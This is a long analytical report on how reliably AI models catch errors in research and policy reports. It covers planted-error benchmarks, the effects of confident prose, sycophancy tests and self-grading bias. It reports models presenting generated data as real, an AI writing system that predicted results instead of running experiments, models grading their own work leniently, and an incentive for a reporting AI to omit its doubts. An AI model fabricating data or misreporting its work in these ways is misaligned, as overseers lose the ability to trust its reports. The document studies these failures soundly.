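| Experiment | Models | Errors in each paper | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, November 2025 | Five leading models of 2025 | 1 | 20% to 39% in ten guesses |
| Alharbi, August 2026 | Two older open-weight models | 2.6 on average | 12%, or 22% with the verification prompt |
| Hamroun, October 2026 | Four current models | 1 | 17% to 60.5% |
| Rust's team, October 2026 | 15 models | 14 | 53% to 96%, and up to 99% on new papers |

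Better models explain part of the rise, but not why two experiments from the same month disagree. Part of the gap between their highest scores is a selection effect, because the medical experiment tested 15 models and Hamroun tested four, and the best of 15 will usually beat the best of four. But the worst of 15 should also do worse than the worst of four, and it did better. The weakest model in the medical experiment found 53% of the errors, almost the same share as Hamroun's strongest and three times the share of Hamroun's weakest. So the medical errors were probably easier to find, or the judges counted more reviews as having found them.

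They were probably easier. The 14 types include biased randomisation and problems with ethical approval, which medical reviewers look for in every trial. A model can find such errors by working through a list of standard questions about trials, without understanding much about the particular disease or treatment. A list like this wouldn't work for the FLAWS errors, because each one undermined a claim specific to its paper. A model had to work out what the argument depended on and then notice the passage where it failed.

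Standard questions would help catch some of the flaws in the clinic report. Whether the analysts planned their subgroups in advance is a familiar question about any trial, so a model trained on thousands of trial reports should check it. But whether heart-failure clinics belong in the same average as general clinics depends on this region's clinics. A 96% detection rate on trial errors is therefore a better guide to the third finding than to the first.

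Filtering for difficulty can change a score just as much. Suppose researchers plant 60 obvious errors, of which a model finds 90%, and 40 subtle ones, of which it finds 30%. The model finds 54 + 12 = 66 of the 100. If a filter removes the obvious errors first, the same model scores 30%. Only the unfiltered score is a forecast of how the model would do on reports with that mixture of errors. FLAWS filters on purpose, because a hard test separates strong models from weak ones. Its 39% is therefore not an estimate of the share of all serious errors that GPT 5 would have caught in 2025.

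The rules for counting a hit differ as well. FLAWS scores a hit by its location. If a planted sentence contradicts a table and the model flags the table, it may get no credit even though it found the contradiction. It still gets credit if it flags the planted sentence for the wrong reason. Alharbi's rule makes such lucky hits less likely by requiring the right explanation. When a judge compares a whole review with an answer key, as in the medical experiment, the reviewing model doesn't have to rank the errors it reports. This matters because GPT 5's score doubled when it had ten guesses instead of three.

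### Testing the highest scores

The models may have scored 96% on papers from a famous old experiment because they remembered the answers. The 2008 article about which errors reviewers miss has been available for years, and the three trials that the *BMJ* team altered had already been published. A model that had memorised an original trial could notice that the altered version was different, but this wouldn't help it find errors in a new report.

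The trials from 2026 are a good check on whether memory of the old papers inflated the scores. If it had, the models should have done worse on the new papers, but Opus 5.5 did slightly better. This doesn't rule out every kind of memory. The new papers contain the same 14 types of error, so a model that had learned the list from the 2008 article could use it on both sets. A model trained late enough in 2026 might also have seen some of the new trials in their original form. Testing a third set of papers, with types of error never used before, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

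The choice of judges looks worse, because Anthropic's models marked a test that an Anthropic model won. *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026) cites a criticism of another study that used one AI model to judge another's reviews, on the grounds that AI models think alike. The judges in the medical experiment had less room for favouritism, since they only compared reviews with a fixed key, without being told who had written them. They might still have recognised an error more readily when it was described in a familiar way. But GPT-6.1 Sol scored 94% with the same judges, so any bias towards Anthropic can have lowered its score by at most six points. That could have decided which model came first, but it can't explain why models from both companies beat people by more than 60 points.

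The judges may also have been too generous to every model. Suppose they wrongly gave credit for half of all the errors a model had missed. A model with a true detection rate of t would then have a reported rate of t + 0.5 × (1 − t). The best model's reported 96% would mean a true rate of 92%, which is still excellent, but the weakest model's reported 53% would mean a true rate of only 6%. Judges that lenient are unlikely, but the low end of the range depends on the marking much more than the high end does, because weaker models have more misses that could be wrongly credited.

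The most serious gap is that neither Гоменюк nor Geekweek Interia gives a false alarm rate, and papers with 14 errors each are poorly suited to measuring one. A better test would run the same models on the unaltered trials from 2026 and have statisticians check the objections. Hamroun's results are a reason to expect many false alarms. According to Li, researchers with papers at a large AI conference ranked nitpicking and excessive length among the three main weaknesses of the AI reviews they received, although they preferred those reviews to human ones in most categories. Li also describes an AI review that made more than 30 points about a single paper, and considers spotting errors a strength of AI but a task that has little in common with ordinary peer review.

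A 30-point review can look very good in the medical experiment. If 14 of its points match the planted errors, nearly half of the review is correct even if every other point is wrong. Suppose instead that a model writes 30 points about a clinic report whose only serious flaw is the choice of baseline, and one of them identifies that flaw. The model's recall is 100%, but the manager has to find that point among 29 others and may well give up before reaching it.

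## Errors planted in automated policy reports and financial statements

Most of those experiments used papers written by people. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott study automated reports, so their September 2026 test is closer to the health authority's situation. The reports are economics papers that estimate the effect of a policy, such as a tax, a subsidy or a law, on some outcome.

Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes how its system writes policy papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, comes up with a question, downloads real data from public sources, writes and runs the analysis, drafts the paper and revises it after feedback. Eleven models from seven providers rank the ideas, review the drafts and audit the code, and no model evaluates its own work. The finished papers then compete in a tournament against articles from two leading economics journals. A catalogue entry, also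 titled *Project APE*, lists the judge as another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Models have therefore reviewed these papers several times before an outside overseer sees them.

### A codebook of errors

Writing an answer key requires deciding what counts as an error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott wrote the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED), a codebook for policy evaluations. They tested version 0.92 and expect to keep revising it, as doctors do with the International Classification of Diseases. They believe it covers the most important concerns but don't claim it covers every error an overseer could find.

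They illustrate what they want from an automated overseer, which they call a verifier, with an imagined paper that claims to have downloaded data from the US Census Bureau, run a two-way fixed effects regression and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. This regression gives every place and every period its own average level, so the estimate comes from places whose outcomes changed differently after the policy. A reliable verifier should report any part of the claim that is wrong. A model can often judge from the text whether the regression suits the policy, but confirming the 15 points requires rerunning the analysis. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a model do this for published articles.

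The benchmark measures recall only for the kinds of error in the codebook, so its scores are weak evidence of how well models catch errors that nobody thought to classify. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report from *The Economist* about a related experiment by the economist Alexis Akira Toda on papers in economic theory. The experiment found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but can't yet reliably replace the person who knows where to look. Researchers do some of that looking in advance when they write a codebook.

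### From 30% to 99%

Recall on papers with one planted error rose quickly.

| Date | Best recall | Errors missed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, first reasoning models | about 30% | about 70 |
| February 2026 | about 83% | about 17 |
| July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol | 99% | 1 |

The last step matters most to someone relying on the verifier's passes, although it looks the smallest in the recall column. The number of missed errors fell by a factor of about 17 between February and July, compared with a factor of four over the previous year. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott cite a rule of thumb that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy took from self-driving cars, that each additional nine of reliability, such as the step from 90% to 99%, takes about as much work as all the earlier nines together. By that rule, 99.9% could be a long way off.

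The 99% is also the best score in a large field, and the highest of many scores is partly luck. By September the benchmark covered 80 configurations, each a model or group of models with particular settings. Suppose ten of them had a true recall of 97% and each took a separate test with 100 planted errors. Each would have a 19% chance of scoring 99% or better, and there would be an 89% chance that at least one of them did. On a shared test their luck would be more alike, so the 89% would be lower. A true recall of 97% would still be excellent, but it would mean three times as many missed errors as a recall of 99%.

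### Two errors, and the same paper twice

Recall falls when a paper contains more than one error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured this on 18 of the configurations, using papers with two errors each. The fall matters because bad reports usually have more than one error, and the clinic report has four. A verifier that has a 99% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, finds all four 96% of the time. If its recall drops to 90% because there are several errors, it finds all four only 66% of the time.

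It's unclear why a second error makes the first harder to find. A model may focus its review on the most striking problem, much as some of the *BMJ* reviewers may have stopped once they had grounds for rejection. Yet in the clinical-trial test by Rust's team, the best model found 96% of the errors even though every paper contained 14. Those errors were of familiar types, so a model could look for each type in turn instead of stopping after the first error it found. If that explanation is right, asking about baselines, subgroups and shrinkage in separate runs should catch some of the missed errors, but it would also produce more objections to check.

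A further panel, of ten configurations, tested whether verifiers give repeatable results, which recall alone doesn't show. A verifier with 90% recall might find the same 90 of 100 errors every time, so a second run would add nothing and the authority would need a different model to find the rest. Or it might find each error in nine runs out of ten, so two runs together would find 99%.

The two-error and repeat tests omit some of the newest models, so we can't assume that a verifier with 99% recall on single errors would have the same recall on the clinic report.

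Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the verifiers' confidence scores are too poorly calibrated to decide when a human can skip a report. Suppose the authority skips 500 reports that a verifier rates as 95% likely to be sound. It would expect 25 of them to be flawed, but if only 80% are sound, 100 are flawed.

### Whether the objections are right

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with a different model, Codex 5.5 on its high setting, which had the best recall when they chose it. An expert, Bente Presse, judged whether the model's findings were valid.

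Codex 5.6 Sol could have improved on its predecessor by detecting errors better or simply by objecting more often. Suppose the older model caught 95 of 100 planted errors and made 25 mistaken objections. Its precision would be 95 ÷ 120, or 79%. If its successor caught 99 and made 99 mistaken objections, its precision would be 50%. Quoting "99% recall and 79% precision" would combine the newer model's recall with the older model's precision, and neither model achieved both. A buyer needs both figures for the same model, on the same papers and with the same instructions.

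### The first 1,000 papers

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had finished scanning all 1,000 APE papers by September. *The Economist* published the result in November, and Cowen quotes it. Every paper had at least one error, and 842 had at least one severe error, which in some cases invalidated the main result.

Finding no clean papers is weak evidence by itself. If a verifier raised an average of seven mistaken objections per paper, scattered at random, a flawless paper would have only an e⁻⁷, or about 0.1%, chance of receiving none. The count of severe errors is much stronger evidence. If each of the 842 papers had just one severe finding, and only half of those findings were correct, 421 papers would still have a severe error. The project's own model reviewers had already reviewed all of these papers.

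For comparison, *The Economist* and Refine, a firm that verifies research, checked 100 articles accepted by the top five economics journals in 2026. Refine used several models and had a person review the serious errors. One article in ten had a grave error. *The Economist* warns that the two exercises aren't directly comparable, and only this one included a human check. But the gap between 84% and 10% is so large that differences in method probably don't explain all of it.

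A high rate of flawed reports changes how an authority should use its verifier. If the 842 figure is right, and the verifier again has 99% recall and wrongly flags 10% of sound reports, it flags about 834 flawed reports and 16 sound ones, so 98% of its flags are right. It passes 151 reports, of which 8, or about one in 18, are flawed. Flags are therefore more reliable than passes, whereas when only 2% of reports were flawed, almost every pass was right and most flags were wrong. If recall on natural errors were 70%, the verifier would pass 395 reports, of which 253 would be flawed, so a pass would give little assurance that a report was sound.

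### What checking costs

The price of automated checking has fallen even faster than recall has risen. The lowest price for reaching 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year, halving roughly every eight weeks. For 20% recall, it fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that ensembles, groups of models whose findings are combined, were highly cost-effective when built largely from open-weight models.

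Ten verifiers that each find 20% of the errors would together find 89% of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if they worked independently. They would find fewer if some errors were harder to find than others, as was the case for the human reviewers. If each model also made three mistaken objections that no other model made, a statistician would have to read and dismiss 30 per report. At ten minutes each, that would take five hours, longer than the afternoon needed to read the report without help. A cheap ensemble therefore saves money only if another step removes most of the mistaken objections before they reach a person.

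### Do the accounts add up?

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, May 2026) asked models whether a company's financial statements were numerically consistent. Its main finding was that models raised mistaken objections. The task should suit an automated checker because accounts must follow fixed rules. For instance, assets must equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity.

Panda started with the annual filings of 43 large American companies. Each set had a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement, with an average of 37 figures for the current year. Panda first made sure that the original figures were consistent, then made copies with a single error in each. A program picked a figure and moved it up or down by between 0.5% and 20%. The errors fell into four categories:

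- arithmetic, where items no longer add up to the stated total;
- links between statements, where, for example, the cash flow statement ends with a different amount of cash from the balance sheet;
- links between years, where last year's closing balance differs from this year's opening balance;
- magnitude, where one figure is off by a controlled percentage, to find out how small an error a model can detect.

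Panda removed the cases in which the altered figure didn't appear in the version the models saw, because no reader could have found those errors. That left 105 sets of statements for the main comparison, 43 clean and 62 with an error.

Fourteen models completed the test with a prompt that listed common relationships to check. Nine of them labeled at least 41 of the 43 clean statements (95%) inconsistent. On clean statements, these nine did little better than a program that always answers "inconsistent", which would be right in 62 of all 105 cases (59%).

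Sound accounts can look wrong for ordinary reasons. If a table shows cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory but leaves out a small item called "other current assets", the visible items add up to less than the total, and a model that assumes the list is complete will report an error. A model can also report a false error by applying the rule that net income should match the change in retained earnings, the profits a company has kept. If a company earns $10 billion and pays $4 billion of it to shareholders, its retained earnings correctly rise by only $6 billion. Panda attributes the difficulty to such missing information and to assumptions that the prompt encourages.

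One model found all 62 errors and raised no false alarms on the clean statements when the figures were exact. When Panda rounded the figures, as companies do in practice, the model still raised no false alarms but found only 49 of the 62 errors (79%). Rounding makes small errors hard to tell apart from ordinary rounding differences. If a figure of $150.0 million is wrong by 0.5%, it becomes $150.75 million and prints as 151 instead of 150. Correct figures can also disagree by one after rounding, because 3.4 and 3.4 make 6.8, which prints as 3 + 3 = 7. A checker has to tolerate such gaps to avoid flagging correct accounts, so it will miss some real errors.

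Even with no false alarms on 43 sound statements, a model's false alarm rate remains somewhat uncertain. A model that wrongly flags 6.7% of sound statements would still flag none of the 43 about one time in twenty. When errors are rare, a rate of 7% could mean that most of the model's flags are wrong. About 100 sound statements would be enough to distinguish a 7% rate from zero, since a model with a 7% rate would flag none of them less than one time in a thousand.

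Checklists may also lead models to flag sound documents. Panda included clean documents, and most of the models flagged nearly all of them. Alharbi tried a verification prompt only on papers with planted errors. Panda's main comparison didn't include a prompt without the checklist, so the checklist may not be the cause. An authority that writes its own checklist should still test it on reports known to be sound before counting the errors caught.

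### Which of the four flaws these tests cover

The clinic report's flaws differ in how much evidence there is about them.

| Flaw | Nearest planted error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selection effect in who gets counted | Biased randomisation in clinical trials | Direct, for trials |
| Selection effect in which results appear | Flaws in methods or statistics, in Hamroun's test | By analogy |
| Wrong baseline | Numbers that contradict a table, or last year's accounts | By analogy |
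| Invented confidence measure | Numbers with no source in an AI system's records | By a distant analogy |
| Misused shrinkage | None close to it | No specific result |

Biased randomisation is a true selection effect, and every model found more than half of the errors in the clinical-trial test that included it. The comparison of called and uncalled patients in the clinic example has a similar fault, which a model should notice if it checks how patients ended up in each group. Choosing one subgroup out of 20 is different because experimenters can plant it in a document only if they leave some trace, such as a methods paragraph that mentions the other 19. A high score would then show that models can use the trace, but real reports often have none.

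Panda's accounting test is less relevant to baselines than it looks, because its errors between years are figures that don't match. A report that readmissions have "fallen 12% since year three" contains no such mismatch, and neither does the 84% accuracy. The overseer has to question the choice of year or comparison, and a model could get a perfect score on Panda's test without doing either.

The closest work on invented numbers checks them against an AI system's records rather than judging the finished document alone. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 compared numbers in AI-written papers with record entries that might support them. It recognised 97% of the claims that had a source, but 11 of the 102 claims it certified were not traceable. A check like this should catch the clinic report's "92% confidence" if the number appears nowhere in the records. It could well pass the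 number if the system had asked itself how confident it was and saved the answer, even though there would still be no evidence that its past confidence ratings had been accurate.

With 99% recall on policy papers, a verifier must have caught most errors of any common kind, but it could have missed every error of a rare kind. If wrong baselines made up 10% of the planted errors, the verifier must have found at least 90% of them. If misused shrinkage made up 1%, it could have missed every case. Shrinkage is a specialised technique that many policy evaluations never use, so high overall recall is weak evidence that a verifier can catch its misuse.

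A health authority that relies on shrunk clinic rates could run the missing test itself. It would take 50 sound reports and write two versions of each. In one, the report shrinks a heart-failure clinic's rate towards the 15% average for all clinics, even though it gives a 28% average for similar clinics. In the other, the same numbers belong to a general clinic, for which 15% is the right target. A competent overseer would object to the first version and accept the second. To test confidence measures, one version would give "92%" with no explanation, and the other would add that statisticians had rechecked 50 earlier findings with that label and confirmed 46.

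Testing both the flawed and sound versions of each report matters because a model may have learned to object to the word "shrinkage" or to any stated confidence. If it objected to 45 of the 50 flawed reports and 40 of the 50 sound ones, its recall would be 90% and its false alarm rate 80%, and the authority would learn almost nothing from its objections. If it objected to 45 flawed reports and 3 sound ones, the authority could start to rely on it for that flaw, though with only 50 reports of each kind, the 90% recall could be off by about eight percentage points either way.

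## Whether fluent writing and framing change a model's verdict

Good writing used to be a sign of good research. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that papers written without a language model were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed venue if their prose was more complex, but that in papers written with a model's help, complex prose often disguised weak work. Automated reports are nearly always fluent, so an overseer that still treats fluency as a sign of quality will rate them too highly.

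Most of the experiments with planted errors checked whether a review mentioned the flaw. But a health authority with hundreds of reports to sort may read only the overseer's mark or recommendation. If the overseer notices a flaw but still recommends the report, that authority is no better off than if the overseer had missed it.

### Faults that barely lower the mark

Most of Alexander's seven planted faults, each in its own copy of a project on earthquakes, lowered the marks only slightly. The table gives the full results as average marks from the two strictest graders and from all seven graders.

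| Copy | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 92% | 95% |
| Random numbers described as downloaded data | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Adjustment for latitude described in the paper but missing from the model | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| Wrong headline result | 82% | 87% | 92% |
| Test script that checks nothing | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| Wrong source named for the data | 83% | 90% | 93% |
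| Causal claim from a model that measures only an association | 85% | 86% | 93% |
| Broken reference to a table | 84% | 93% | 95% |

An authority that accepted every report with an average of at least 90% would have accepted six of the seven faulty copies.

The rubric required a zero for fabricated data, and the instructions told graders to check for generated data and quote the evidence, so the zeros are weak evidence of what the models themselves consider important. The rubric also gives zero to a project that uses data from Kaggle, a website that hosts datasets, though this only breaks a rule for a university course and is not a serious scientific fault. The graders also had the code, whereas an overseer with only the finished paper would have read that the numbers came from the US Geological Survey.

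The rubric also explains some of the small deductions. Graders could take off only the one point for cross-references, out of 108, for a broken reference, so that copy's score of 95% isn't evidence that they overlooked the error. Stating what the analysis estimates is also worth one point, although a causal claim that the model can't support should lose marks elsewhere too. The small deduction for the wrong headline result is harder to justify. Graders took off 3 percentage points on average, but the error affects the title, abstract, introduction, results and discussion, which are together worth 30 points, or 28% of the total.

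Some of these differences are noise. When a model graded the same project three times, its marks differed by almost 4 points on average, or about 2 points for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol's deduction of 15 points for the missing adjustment is far too large to be noise, and its deductions of 5 and 6 points for the headline and the causal claim are probably too large as well. Opus 5.5 gave the copy with the causal claim 3 points more than the original. That fault would not earn marks, so a gap of 3 points can evidently arise by chance. Apart from the zero, Opus 5.5 deducted more than 3 points only for the missing adjustment, which lost 5.

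Opus 5.5 marked 56 projects by real students 41 points lower on average than the teaching assistants had, and GPT-6 Sol marked them 48 points lower. Yet Opus 5.5 gave the correct headline and the wrong one the same mark, 82%. A low average mark therefore isn't evidence that a model is good at finding serious faults, just as the high marks from the two reviewers in Alharbi's audit weren't evidence that the papers were good.

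Without the graders' comments, these marks don't show which faults Opus 5.5 noticed. The experiment also used only one project, and a fault might have lowered the mark more in a project with fewer other strengths.

### Naming a flaw and preferring the flawed design

Experiments that record a model's reasoning show that it can identify a flaw and still reach the wrong verdict. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took proposals for experiments from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw. The proposals were about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changed 2% of the text. Models had to choose the sounder version in each pair twice, once with the original first and once with it second. Claude Opus 5 was right both times for 77.9% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

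An older model, Opus 4.6, was right in about 66% of single comparisons but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. It must have changed its answer with the order in about 46% of pairs, since each of those pairs has one right answer out of two (43 + 46 ÷ 2 = 66). Ebadian and colleagues had another model read the explanations for the correct answers in those pairs, and 92% of those explanations identified the planted flaw. So in roughly 42% of all pairs, Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in one order and preferred the flawed design in the other. The best models changed their answer in roughly 15% to 20% of pairs.

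Some mistakes recur in the models' explanations for their wrong choices. One model acknowledged that the flawed design leaked information, but preferred it because it disclosed the leak. Another favoured a design because it followed common practice in the field. A model could make the same mistake with the clinic report if the report's second finding read "Following standard practice, we report accuracy across all patients." That sentence would be true and sound careful, but 84% accuracy would still be worse than the 85% achieved by always making the same prediction.

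These results probably exaggerate how often models make such mistakes on ordinary flaws, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models found easy. Some of the remaining pairs were also faulty. After people with graduate training in machine learning checked a sample, the team estimated that 86% were valid. A judge that was perfect on the valid pairs and guessed on the others would score 86 + 14 × 0.25, or about 90%. Opus 5 scored about 12 points below that, and 22 points below 100%.

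The comparison was in one respect too easy, because an overseer usually has one report and no sound copy to compare it with. When models scored each proposal separately, Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Every model did worse when scoring proposals separately than when it saw both versions.

Models chose better when told that one of the two designs contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. They also did better when they received separate reviews of the two designs that sorted the problems by severity. This supports having an overseer list and rank its objections before giving a verdict. The hints are riskier because they might lead a model to invent a flaw in a sound report. The experiment couldn't test this, since one design in every pair was flawed.

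Other studies have reported findings similar to those of Ebadian and colleagues. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes cases in which a model grading mathematics identified a student's key error but still gave too high a mark. In *BadScientist* (October 2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues found that model reviewers recommended papers while flagging concerns about their integrity.

### Confident prose and polished prose

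The best evidence about writing style comes from *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which used 504 papers submitted to the ICLR conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident style and in a hedged one, with instructions to leave the scientific content unchanged. In the clinic report, the confident version might read "Follow-up calls clearly cut readmissions" and the hedged one "Follow-up calls appear to have cut readmissions."

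Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. In the last two columns of the table, a rating above 4.5 counts as acceptance.

| Reviewer | Confident version rated higher | Hedged version rated higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
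| Gemma3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models preferred confident prose. The last column roughly indicates how many decisions change by chance, since there is no obvious reason to reward hedging. Gemini's ratings vary a lot when it reviews the same paper repeatedly, so most of its changed decisions are probably noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is much steadier, and for about one paper in five, it accepted only the confident version. Its decisions were the most sensitive to confidence even though its ratings agreed most closely with those of human reviewers, so a model can agree with people on ordinary papers and still be influenced by style. Gemma3 and Qwen3 VL rarely changed a decision because they accepted nearly everything.

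Hedging lowers a paper's rating more than confident wording raises it. All six models rated the hedged versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 rated the confident versions significantly above the originals. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also added hedges to the confident versions, and all three models they tested gave lower ratings. The hedging in the hedged versions was heavy, at 13.6 expressions per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals.

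Part of the penalty may be justified. "Calls appear to have cut readmissions" is a weaker claim than "Calls cut readmissions", and a reviewer could reasonably give it less credit. An automatic check of whether each rewrite kept the facts gave the hedged versions the lowest score, 0.895 out of 1, compared with 0.965 for the confident ones. Removing hedges and similar expressions raised the hedged versions' score to 0.935. The penalty is still a problem for anyone who wants honest reports, because an AI system whose reports have to pass such a reviewer would do better by leaving out its doubts about Clinic A.

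Polished writing had much less effect than confident writing. Macharla Vasu and colleagues made another pair of versions, one with the wider vocabulary and more varied sentences that linguists associate with native English writers, and one with the plainer style they associate with non-native writers. None of the six models significantly preferred either version. At least three of the models could tell the versions apart, since all three favoured the native version when instructed to give weight to style. But both versions were grammatical and good enough to publish, so the experiment doesn't show how models treat bad writing.

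Some other studies did find that polishing had an effect. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) had a model polish human-written papers, paragraph by paragraph, without changing their content. After the model had polished 40% of the text, the average score from an older reviewer model, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the acceptance threshold of 6. In the same study, papers written entirely by a model had an acceptance rate of 78%, compared with 49% for human-written papers, even though the system that wrote them had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. When people compared 15 pairs of papers on the same topics, they preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgements and the model-written one in 33.3%. Those pairs had the largest gaps in the reviewer's scores, so people and the reviewer probably disagreed less across the whole set.

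Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that automated rewriting raised model reviewers' scores without any new results. The rewriting sometimes went beyond style and added interpretations that the experiments didn't support, but these should have lowered the scores.

Formatting can also matter. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and lists. Four of the models chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time. Two people chose it 57% of the time on average, so readability explains only a small part of the models' preference. The study used general answers, not research reports, but automated reports often have many headings, lists and tables.

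Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would plant a statistical flaw, vary only the quality of the prose and count how often a model finds the flaw. The studies of style measured scores on papers without planted flaws. A model could score confident papers half a point higher and still find just as many errors in them. A health authority could test this by writing a confident and a hedged version of every report in its own test set, flawed or sound. If the model raised the same valid objections to both versions and only its scores changed, the authority could use the objections and ignore the scores.

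### Pressure from the person asking

How someone asks for a review could also affect the model's verdict. A manager might write "I'm a professor of biostatistics and I'm certain this analysis is correct" above the clinic report. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy, so the overseer might approve the report even if it is flawed.

Furtmann and Gerard (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested whether framing changes a model's verdict, using 20 excerpts from the methods sections of clinical research. Ten each contained one major flaw, and the other ten were the same excerpts with the flaw corrected. They sent each excerpt to a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, with seven ways of framing the request and three levels of stated expertise, and repeated every combination five times, for a total of 4,200 responses.

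The models endorsed a flawed excerpt as sound in only 3 of 2,100 responses, all from OpenAI's model. They were no more likely to endorse one when the user claimed confidence, authority or expertise. This is good evidence against simple flattery in a structured review, but the responses cover only ten flaws. A model that missed a quarter of all such flaws would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

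The models were much worse at recognising sound methods. Anthropic's model recommended major revision in 14.5% of its responses to corrected excerpts, and OpenAI's did so in 48.8%. Suppose 200 of 1,000 reports are flawed and both models recommend major revision for all of them. At these rates, Anthropic's model would also recommend it for 116 of the 800 sound reports, so 63% of its recommendations would be right. OpenAI's model would recommend it for 390 sound reports, so only 34% of its recommendations would be right. Both models raised more false alarms through the ChatGPT and Claude apps than through the API, so an authority should test the exact product it plans to use.

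Two framings seemed to increase false alarms on sound excerpts. The p-values for the comparison with a neutral request were 0.02 for pressure from authority and 0.04 for a highly confident user. Neither meets the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083 for comparing six framings with the neutral one. A test of all the framings together gave a p-value of 0.26. The apparent effect could easily be chance, as could the clinic report's finding for patients over 70.

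Models do give way to pressure in some other settings. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, acting as a tutor, softened its position or deferred in roughly 16% to 19% of cases when a student appealed to authority or applied social pressure. The rate hardly depended on how confident the student sounded. One possible reason for the difference is that a tutor is supposed to be encouraging, whereas someone who requests a methods review is asking for criticism. An overseer that only returns a list of objections to a report is more like Furtmann and Gerard's reviewers. If it then discusses those objections with the manager who commissioned the report, it is closer to the tutor, so the authority should keep the original list.

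### Models that grade their own work

A model may also grade its own reports too generously. In Alexander's experiment, models gave their own final projects about 9 points more on average than the other six graders did. Two of the seven models account for most of this gap.

| Model | Own mark minus the other graders' average |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +8 |
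| GLM-5.3 Flash | +4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −7 |

Without Haiku and Gemini, the average difference is close to zero. Those two gave the other models high marks too. Their average mark across all their grading was 78%, compared with 55% from Opus 5.5 and 57% from GPT-6 Sol, so part of their apparent favouritism is general leniency.

Some self-preference may also come from a lack of skill. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a model often prefers its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, rather than because it recognises its own work. When the analysis accounted for each model's skill as a judge, measured self-preference fell by almost 99% on a set of mathematics problems. But on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

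Haiku's grading fits this explanation. Of its own 21 first submissions, 15 received zero because they presented generated data as real. Opus 5.5 gave the 21 submissions an average of 2%, while Haiku gave them 54%. But Haiku also gave full marks to the earthquake project, which another model had written using fabricated data. Haiku often failed to penalise made-up data, whether it was its own or another model's. An overseer from a different company would guard against favouritism, but it would still miss fabricated data if it judged as poorly as Haiku.

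## Checks of published papers: real errors and false alarms

Experimenters who plant an error know what a checker should find. Nobody has a list of the errors in an ordinary published paper, so researchers have scored models on real errors in other ways. Some use errors that authors later admitted, some have experts check a model's objections one at a time, and some ask experts to rate reviews. Scores depend heavily on the method. By one count, 6% of the objections from the best model tested in May 2025 were right. By another, a checker built later that year was right 83% of the time.

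### Errors that authors admitted

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, introduced SPOT, a test made from 83 papers with 91 errors. They took candidates from PubPeer, where readers report problems in published work, and from papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. They kept an error only if the authors had acknowledged it and a reader could see it in the paper without outside data or code. These conditions, and a rule that papers had to be recent, cut more than 27,000 candidates to 83. The authors had corrected 59 of the errors and retracted their papers over the other 32.

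Ten models then listed every error they could find in each paper. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, with 10.1% recall and 3.1% precision. These results are for models from early 2025 and are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The precision figure would be misleading even for those models, because Son and colleagues counted every objection that wasn't on their list as wrong. o3 had a recall of 21.1%, so it found about 19 of the 91 errors. Its precision was 6.1%, so it raised about 315 objections, or nearly four per paper. Even if those objections had included all 91 errors, its precision would have been only 29%. Son and colleagues defend the rule by saying that, in their case studies in mathematics and materials science, models were very unlikely to find real errors that weren't on the list. If papers in other fields contain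 several small mistakes that nobody has reported, the true precision was higher.

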